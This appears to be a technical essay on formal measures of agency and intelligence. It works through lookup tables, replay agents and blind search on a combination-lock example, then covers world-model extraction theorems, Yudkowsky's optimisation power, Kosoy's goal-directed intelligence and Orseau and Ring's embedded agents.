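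If the program in the box is 10,000 bits long and has answered 502 different inputs correctly with 502 different outputs, it can't be a lookup table, because by the formula the table alone would take more than 10,000 bits. It might still be calculating some other function that gives the same outputs for those 502 inputs.

Policies are easier to store than functions with many outputs, because the same few actions repeat. For example, a task might have 30 observations, each 0 or 1, followed by a choice between two actions. A table with a row for every sequence of observations would have 2^30 rows, about a billion. If both actions are equally common, the table takes at least 35 billion bits by Harwood's formula, about 4.4 gigabytes. A table that listed the rows in a fixed order would not need to store the observations, but it would still take one bit per row, about 134 megabytes.

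A replay agent that acts after each of the 30 observations needs to store only 30 actions. An enumerating agent needs a few lines of code to generate sequences, and almost the same code works for a task of any length.

| Steps in the task | Rows in the table | Actions to replay | Length of enumerating program | Sequences to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | a few lines | 1,024 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 30 | a few lines | 1.1 billion |
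| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 100 | a few lines | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The second and last columns are identical. The lookup table makes up for its lack of knowledge with length and the enumerating agent does so with running time, so a limit on length excludes only the lookup table. A length limit that allows an agent with a world model, a planner and values will almost certainly also allow a few lines of blind search. Penalising running time does affect the enumerating agent.

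A limit on the agent's length will often still allow a replay agent. A stored sequence of actions for a whole five-minute Atari game takes less than 2 kilobytes, far less than a neural network that plays from the screen. Length counts against replay only when the agent needs different sequences for many situations.

A commenter on Harwood's post pointed out the same gap. The commenter asked whether a program is more like a function or a table if it can check an answer but can only find one by trying every possibility in turn. Harwood replied that a program that can check an answer must already have calculated it. This isn't generally true, because one can check a solution to an equation without knowing how to solve it. On the combination lock, the enumerating agent doesn't need a way to check its answers, because the lock checks them.

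Another commenter doubted that the distinction between a table and a calculation matters if both give the same answers. Harwood replied that their answers eventually differ, because a finite table can't cover an unlimited range of inputs, and that knowing how a program works helps to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested.

### Environments that keep growing

Altair suggests using this difference by itself as a filter. For any finite table, there may be a larger class of environments for which it has no rows. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail research fellowship, turns the idea into a theorem. The post replaces a single environment with an endless series. Each environment contains the previous one and adds a layer of new states. Each also has a finite set of goals that includes all the earlier ones.

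A policy's performance in one of these environments is the sum of its chances of success over every combination of goal and starting state. Its robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments get larger. High performance in one environment does not rule out a lookup table, because a finite table can come arbitrarily close to the optimum there.

Here a lookup table is a finite list of inputs, each paired with an action, plus a default action for every input not on the list. Such a table is not robust. Each input includes the goal and the starting state, so a finite list can include only finitely many combinations of the two. In every other combination, the policy takes its default action throughout. The table's total therefore exceeds that of the default action alone by at most a fixed amount, so in the long run it grows no faster.

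For example, suppose every new layer adds 100 tasks that each require the agent to alternate between pressing left and right. A policy that always presses left fails them all. A lookup table that covers the first ten layers completes 1,000 tasks, but none in later layers. A policy that alternates completes all 100,000 tasks in the first thousand layers.

To draw a conclusion about a policy's structure, the post assumes that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads the goal, starting state and history one symbol at a time, changing state as it reads, and takes the action attached to its final state. Under this assumption, a policy that is more robust than every policy that always takes the same action can't be a lookup table, and at least two actions must each be its response to infinitely many inputs.

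These inputs include strings with more symbols than the automaton has internal states, so it must revisit a state while reading them. It must therefore contain a cycle for each of the two actions. The post counts these as two cycles because they lead to different actions, but a single cycle can serve as both if it passes through states with different actions. A lookup table needs only one cycle, in which it keeps giving its default action.

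The post acknowledges that these cycles are far from a world model or a planner. The alternating policy in the example has them, even though it is a replay agent that ignores everything it observes. A machine that enters the code 0110 over and over has them too. An enumerating agent for locks of a fixed length is also a finite automaton, and it enters such a cycle once it starts repeating a code that contains both digits. An enumerating agent for locks of any length needs unlimited memory to keep its place on the list, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The post extends the result to pushdown automata, which have a simple kind of unlimited memory, but leaves Turing machines for future work.

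The theorem also requires the single-action policies to do very badly. Robustness depends only on the rate of growth, so a policy that always presses left and completes 1 per cent of the tasks in every layer is as robust as one that completes them all. The theorem then doesn't apply to either policy.

### How much one goal reveals

Another approach is to measure how much information a policy contains about the environment, regardless of how the policy works. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) does this for an agent with a single goal. The environment has n states, with m possible actions in each. The agent always sees the current state, has no memory and chooses one fixed action per state, so it has m^n possible policies. Its goal is to maximise a reward that is not the same in every state.

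An observer at first considers all possible transition probabilities for the environment equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

The proof divides the space of possible environments by which policy is best. Exact ties have probability zero. The parts are equal in size, because swapping the effects of the actions that two policies choose turns an environment where one policy is best into one where the other is. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in m^n, which provides log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits of information. The result holds for total reward over more than one step, discounted reward and long-run average reward.

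In an environment with 20 states and five actions, the policy contains about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore be optimal for one goal while containing very little information about the world.

The result also doesn't distinguish a lookup table from anything else. A policy with one fixed action per state is itself a small table, with n rows of log₂ m bits each, and the theorem shows that none of those bits is wasted. The theorem leaves out deterministic environments because they too have probability zero, but the ten-digit lock still illustrates the point. With 1,024 equally likely codes, knowing the right one provides ten bits of information, and a replay agent that stores the code has all ten.

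### Extracting a world model from many goals

An agent that can achieve many different goals has to contain much more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a policy that receives a goal along with its history. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of steps.

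The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. The agent can be suboptimal, but its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its first action can work out approximately how the environment behaves. The method is to offer it bets. Suppose we want to know the probability p that pressing a button in a certain room opens a door. We give the agent a choice between two goals:

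1. First raise the left hand, then press the button 100 times and have the door open at most k times.
2. First raise the right hand, then press the button 100 times and have the door open more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which outcome it is betting on. If p is 0.3, an optimal agent raises its right hand for every k up to 29 and its left hand from 30 onwards. The switch at 30 out of 100 gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate above zero may switch a little too early or too late, but with N presses the error is at most

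√(p(1 − p)/(N(1 − δ))).

With 100 presses and a failure rate of 0.1, that is about 0.05. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment.

In a deterministic environment, every probability p is 0 or 1, so the formula gives an error of zero. An agent with any failure rate below 1 can't bet on an outcome that never happens, so its choices reveal the environment exactly.

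The goals must extend more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent reveals nothing useful about the probabilities if it is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely. For example, it would press the left button rather than the right whether their chances of success were 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent.

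They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the extracted models would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### How strong the assumptions are

A low failure rate on every goal is a demanding requirement. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic agent chooses its actions from only the current state and goal, and is not optimal, no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. Small weaknesses can compound over many steps. An agent that is 1 per cent less likely than an optimal agent to complete each step has only 37 per cent of the optimal success rate after 100 steps, and less than 1 per cent after 459. Lu and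 colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, although their procedure needs the true probability of each transition for comparison.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst case with an average over the betting goals and allows agents to choose at random. The extracted model is then accurate on average if the agent's losses are small on average. Deeper goals alone do not guarantee an accurate model, because part of the permitted error depends only on those losses. Nayebi also stresses that the structure an agent must have depends on what the tasks test, since no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction that never affects its success.

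Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the goals in these bets have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right room and press the button as often as required, just as a planner would. Only the first decision requires knowledge of the environment, and an agent that tosses a coin for it and then wanders still achieves at least half the best possible success rate. For agents that choose at random, Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and suspects that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

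He extends the theorem to agents that can't see the true state, as long as the goals still refer to it. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without any knowledge of how the environment works.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't exclude a lookup table. A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would meet the performance requirement, and the same bets would recover a model of the environment from its entries. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

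### What a changing goal does to replay and search

In a deterministic environment, an agent that repeats one fixed sequence of actions from the same starting state always gets the same result, so it can't achieve two goals that require different results.

For example, the lamp on the ten-digit lock lights only when the agent presses 1. Suppose the lock has no fixed code, and each episode instead begins with an instruction to produce a particular pattern of light and dark over ten presses. There are 1,024 possible instructions. A replay agent that ignores them produces the same pattern every time, so it obeys one and fails the other 1,023. An agent that follows instructions never fails, so the replay agent's failure rate in Richens and colleagues' sense is 1, the worst possible.

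A table that lists the key presses for every instruction would succeed. It would need 10,240 bits for ten presses and about 32 billion for 30, so a limit on program length soon rules it out. A program that presses 1 for light and 0 for dark needs only one line, however many presses are required. Someone who knows that only one of the two keys lights the lamp can find out which one by giving this program an instruction and watching what it presses.

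An agent that tries every sequence will score well only if the goal changes rarely. If the same instruction stayed in force for 100,000 episodes, the agent would average about 0.995, as it did on the original lock, and could then start again for the next instruction. If the instruction changes at random after every episode, the agent's average falls to about 0.001, as it did when the code on the screen kept changing.

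An agent that tries programs instead of sequences can still find the one that follows instructions. From then on it behaves exactly like an agent that understood the lamp from the start, and an observer could extract the same model from its policy. The bets are harder for it if it has had no chance to practise, because it has to commit itself with its first action.

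## Measures that charge for program length and computing time

A blind search program can be just a few lines long, so it fits within almost any limit on program length. To give such programs lower scores, a measure has to count computing time as well. The debate about how to do this goes back to a measure that counts neither program length nor computing time.

### Optimisation power

In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed to measure a mind by the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good, by the mind's own preferences, as the one it achieved. This chance is the number of outcomes at least that good divided by the number of all possible outcomes. Optimisation power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 over this chance. The second-best of eight outcomes is worth two bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome is worth about 20.

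Opening the ten-digit lock scores ten bits, because only one code in 1,024 works. An agent that reads the code from a screen scores ten bits, and so does the sequence enumerator after hundreds of failures. Tim Tyler objected in the comments that the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search if one ignores the number of attempts, the time and the resources.

Shane Legg objected that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. Even a tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the agent can tell when it is getting closer. An agent needs at most 100 failures to find a 100-digit binary code on the lock where a wrong press leads to a dead end, yet opening that lock is worth 100 bits. A plain 20-digit lock takes more than 500,000 attempts on average but is worth only 20 bits. Legg concluded that a very simple program on modest hardware could get a very high score without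 being a powerful mind.

A comment in the 2012 discussion *How to measure optimisation power* makes the same point with two problems. One is to find the number that must be added to x to give z. The other is to find values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true, for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the problems are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, a pocket calculator gets as many bits for the subtraction as a machine that solves every logical formula.

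Yudkowsky replied that power is only one ingredient of intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimisation. He suggests dividing the power by the resources used. If attempts are the only resource counted, the enumerator gets about 0.00004 bits per attempt on the 20-digit lock, and an agent that reads the code gets 20 bits per attempt. He accepted that brute force could get the maximum score for power. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he says that a program that provably plays perfect draughts is the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient.

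Dividing by resources does not penalise replay, since an agent that has stored the right code opens the lock at once with almost no computation. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky partly answers this by calling something an optimisation process only if it reaches the same goal from different starting points and under different conditions. An agent with one stored code fails this test once the code changes, while the enumerator passes.

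### Whether limits already show in the result

In the 2012 discussion, a defender of the measure argued that it includes resources implicitly, because a real system has limited time and memory and scores zero if it spends all its time calculating and achieves nothing. Exhaustive search would win only if the system had unlimited time.

The critic answered that somebody still has to specify the resources, because exhaustive search gets a different score after ten minutes than after ten years. A machine that tries one code per second on a 20-digit binary lock tries 600 codes in ten minutes, which gives it about a 0.06 per cent chance of success and an expected power of about 0.01 bits. If the same program runs for twelve and a half days, it is certain to succeed and get 20 bits.

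The critic then agreed that one can build the limits into the environment, and the defender agreed that an algorithm by itself has no definite score, because the score belongs to a particular system with its code, hardware and power supply. That settles the ambiguity, but exhaustive search still gets the maximum score on any system fast enough to finish.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the random pick with a default, a probability distribution over what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The choice of default greatly affects scores on the lock. Suppose the agent prefers early wins and the default is an enumerator with 1,024 episodes. An agent that wins in the first episode gets ten bits, but one that first wins in the last episode now gets none, because the default always does at least as well. One commenter objected that choosing the default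 is nearly the whole problem, because it means deciding in advance which outcomes are easy to reach.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023) penalises both the policy and the goal. She wants to judge from behaviour alone how far a policy pursues a goal, without knowing the goal in advance.

Every policy is the best possible policy for some goal and some beliefs about the world. A utility function, which scores each possible history, can give points only for doing exactly what the policy does. Alternatively, the beliefs can be that any other action leads to disaster, as in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. If intelligence only required being optimal for some goal and some beliefs, a replay agent would be perfect.

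Kosoy's remedy is to subtract the complexity of the goal and the beliefs. Let U be a computable utility function with values from 0 to 1, and let M be a universal machine. The prior is the universal mixture for M. A policy π has intelligence of at least g if there are a U and an M such that every policy π′ with at least as high an expected utility satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U, M) + g.

The score g(π) is the highest g for which this is possible. Suppose a goal and prior together take 300 bits to describe, and the shortest program that does as well as π is 1,000 bits long. Then π scores at least 700. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. An earlier version of her definition allowed any prior and measured its complexity by the information needed to get to it from the universal mixture.

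If U and M are fixed, the score is roughly Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power with policies as the outcomes, except that a policy of complexity K has weight 2^(−K) instead of all policies having equal weight. Exhaustive search then no longer gets the maximum score, because a program written at random is relatively likely to be a short search program.

### What the trivial agents score

Since π does as well as itself, it is one of the policies π′ in the definition, so g(π) can't exceed K(π) by more than a constant. If the shortest program for the sequence enumerator has 400 bits, its score is at most about 400, whatever its goal is taken to be. If describing the lock and the goal of opening it takes 350 bits, the enumerator's score for that goal is at most about 50. Lengthening the lock's code from ten digits to 1,000 raises the enumerator's optimisation power from ten bits to 1,000,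 but adds only a few bits to its program and to the limit on g.

A stored sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, which on its own would allow a high score. The other half of the definition cancels this, because a utility function that rewards exactly this sequence must contain it, so its complexity is also about 1,000 bits. The same is true of a prior that puts most of its weight on a lock with this code. If the goal and prior contain only the first 500 digits, a policy that stores those 500 does just as well, and the difference is again close to zero. If they contain none of the sequence, as with a lock whose code is unknown, pressing 0 a thousand times has the same chance of success and needs only a very short program.

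A lookup table's size does not affect its score, even though a limit on program length was meant to exclude such tables. K is the length of the shortest program for a policy, not of the program that is running, so a billion-row table that implements "press 1 for light and 0 for dark" scores the same as the one-line rule.

### Five prices and a logarithm

In this unbounded version, computing time is free. Kosoy also has a bounded version, in which a policy is a machine with finitely many internal states. A program writes out a circuit, and in each cycle the circuit works out the next action and the next internal state. She charges for five things:

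- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for computing time in each cycle
- the memory the circuit needs, taken as its depth or its number of state bits, whichever is larger
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program needs while writing it

For a neural network, the second and third would be the cost of running it, and the last two the cost of training it. The total is

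C = L + a·log₂ T + b·S + c·log₂ T′ + d·S′,

where L is the length, T and S are the time and memory in use, T′ and S′ are the time and memory in preparation, and a, b, c and d are prices that one is free to choose. The definition of g stays the same, with C in place of K and a prior that covers only environments a finite machine can run.

Because the penalty uses the logarithm of computing time, searching for an n-bit string adds about as much to it as storing the string. There are 2^n strings to search, and the logarithm of 2^n is n. Storing a 30-bit answer adds 30 to the program's length, while searching for it takes about a billion attempts, which adds about 30 to the penalty if the logarithm has a weight of 1. If Kosoy penalised time directly, the search would add about a billion, and storing the answer would always give the smaller penalty. Levin search makes the same trade between length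 and time. The speed prior penalises environments in a similar way, but Kosoy's measure penalises the agent as well.

### What a search over n bits can earn

A puzzle might take 200 bits to describe and have one correct answer, 1,000 bits long. An agent that stores the answer and one that finds it by blind search before acting carry out the same policy, so they have the same g. Storing the answer takes about 1,000 bits, so the puzzle can justify a score of at most about 800. If a cleverer method needs 250 bits of program and 2^50 steps, which together count as about 300 bits, the limit falls to about 100 for every agent, including the one that searched blindly. A puzzle whose answer is shorter than its description justifies no score.

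Storing the answers incurs a large penalty if the agent meets a different puzzle in every episode. With 1,000 unrelated puzzles and 30-bit answers, a table needs 30,000 bits. A blind search must run again for each puzzle, but the same circuit works for all of them. Suppose each doubling of the search adds a total of one bit to the penalty, and memory adds nothing. The search program contains little apart from the test for a right answer, which the goal also contains. The two tests roughly cancel, so comparing the search with itself limits its score to about 30.

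The bounded version therefore gives blind search some credit, up to about n for a search over n bits, if no more efficient method exists. Kosoy intends this, because she wants a policy to count as goal-directed when finding good actions takes much more work than checking them, as it does when search is necessary. But the credit grows very slowly with computing time. Going from 30 bits to 60 takes about a billion times as much computing and raises the limit by 30.

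The sequence enumerator on the repeated lock is a different case, because the lock tests its guesses. In each cycle the agent only has to read the next digit from a counter, so the penalty for computing time is tiny however many episodes it fails. The counter needs about n bits of memory, which raises the limit on the agent's score a little if the measure also penalises memory. The failed episodes affect the score only if the utility function gives early wins more weight.

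Kosoy uses a similar example, a terminal locked with a password, and reaches much the same conclusion as Hutter about guarantees of fast learning. She thinks the slow search shows that the guarantees are too strong, not that the agents are flawed.

### Short programs that learn well

Comparing a policy with itself also limits the scores of non-trivial agents. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers a short program that approximates AIXI more closely the more computing time it has. A short formula can specify an enormous amount of time. The commenter suggests using the Ackermann function, which gives numbers too large to write out even for small inputs. Such an agent might outperform everything that could run on a real computer and still score no more than a few hundred bits.

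The difficulty extends beyond one example because, when the measure ignores computing time, a program that contains the goal and the prior can search for a good policy, and the search instructions add only a fixed number of bits. If the program could compute each policy's expected utility, every score would stay close to zero. It cannot, because the universal mixture is uncomputable, as Kosoy points out in another exchange. High scores in the unbounded version therefore depend on information that no short program can compute, not on clever use of computing time.

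Kosoy accepted the commenter's point and said this is why she expects the unbounded version to be only a toy model. A realistic version would count computing time. The bounded version does, but its scores depend on four penalty weights with no agreed values.

No program can achieve a perfect score either. AIXI has an infinite g because no computable policy does as well by AIXI's goal and prior, while every computable policy has a finite g. Kosoy states that computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, but how the values in between are distributed is an open question. A policy with n internal states has a score at most on the order of n log n, and nobody knows whether policies come close to this limit. The limit is not very informative for an enumerator, because one for the ten-digit lock passes through more than 10,000 states even though its program is only a few lines long.

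Tossing coins easily produces a complex policy, but Kosoy conjectures that it is hard to produce an intelligent one this way, in the sense that randomly generated policies score on average no higher than about the length of the program that generates them. A proof would extend the argument about stored coin tosses to every policy that draws its complexity from chance. She also conjectured that a perfect policy determines its utility function almost completely. That was false as stated, because the policy can remain optimal when the utility function gives different points to whatever follows an action the policy never takes.

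### Dependence on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter's Υ can change almost completely with the reference machine. Kosoy states that her score, g, changes by at most a constant. Both of its terms are program lengths, so if the complexities that two machines assign never differ by more than 11 bits, each term changes by at most 11 bits and g by at most 22. Under Υ, a difference of 11 bits was enough for Hibbard's machine to bring a replay agent close to the top score.

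Bad machines still exist, but an observer who uses one incurs a penalty. M can be a machine on which "always press 0" is the optimal policy, but the policy gains no credit for this because its own program is so short. Kosoy's measure also removes a second choice built into Υ, which takes the reward signal as the agent's goal, by considering every computable utility function.

But the constant may be large. If two machines differ by 500 bits on some programs, a score of 300 on one of them means little, and the trivial agents score about that much. Near-independence helps most with policies that score far above the constant. Strictly speaking, near-independence also fails in a simpler variant that Kosoy uses to study how to infer goals, because that variant fixes the prior in advance on one machine.

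### An agent inside its environment

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove the penalties for program length and computing time by making the environment run the agent. They start from Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which ranks programs by how well they do on a given computer. In each cycle the program runs for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second, and if it has no action ready, the computer takes a default action. This sets the limits that the critics of optimisation power had asked for. With a million steps per cycle, an agent can check at most about a million possible answers (20 bits' worth) before the cycle ends, though it can continue the search in the next one.

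Orseau and Ring combine this with Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments and remove the separate computer. The agent's program and memory are part of the environment, which can read, alter and destroy them. The environment also carries out the agent's computations by its own rules, so the agent gets as much computing as its surroundings provide and a time limit is no longer necessary. The only explicit limit is on the length of the initial program, which represents the number of bits its programmers are prepared to write, and the agent may grow after the first step.

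The value of an agent with history h is

V(h) = Σ ρ(s | h) · [γ · u(hs) + V(hs)],

where the sum runs over the agent's possible next states s. Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces s, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ is the weight on the current step. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those within the length limit.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, 100 by 100 if the limit is 10,000 bits. The square contains a pattern they call the heart, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy it.

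The Game of Life is deterministic, so if the surrounding cells could be arranged in only one way, a fixed series of defences could be perfect, provided it fitted into the square. With many possible arrangements, the agent has to react to what arrives. An agent that tried one defence after another would lose its heart at the first serious mistake, with no reset. An agent that calculated its way through all possible defences would have to finish before the gliders reached it. Computing time therefore lowers the score through its effect on the result, as the defender of optimisation power had predicted.

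Orseau and Ring also point out that no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all such environments. An environment can deny all reward to one particular agent, as in Lattimore and Hutter's proof about programs, though here it identifies the agent by reading its code.

How much the measure penalises blind search depends on ρ, which is meant to describe the world the agent will live in. Orseau and Ring say they "greatly lack insight into" ρ. Slow search is fatal if ρ gives most of its weight to worlds full of gliders. But a short program that tries every code can again come close to the top score if ρ mostly favours quiet worlds with resettable locks and later rewards still carry enough weight.
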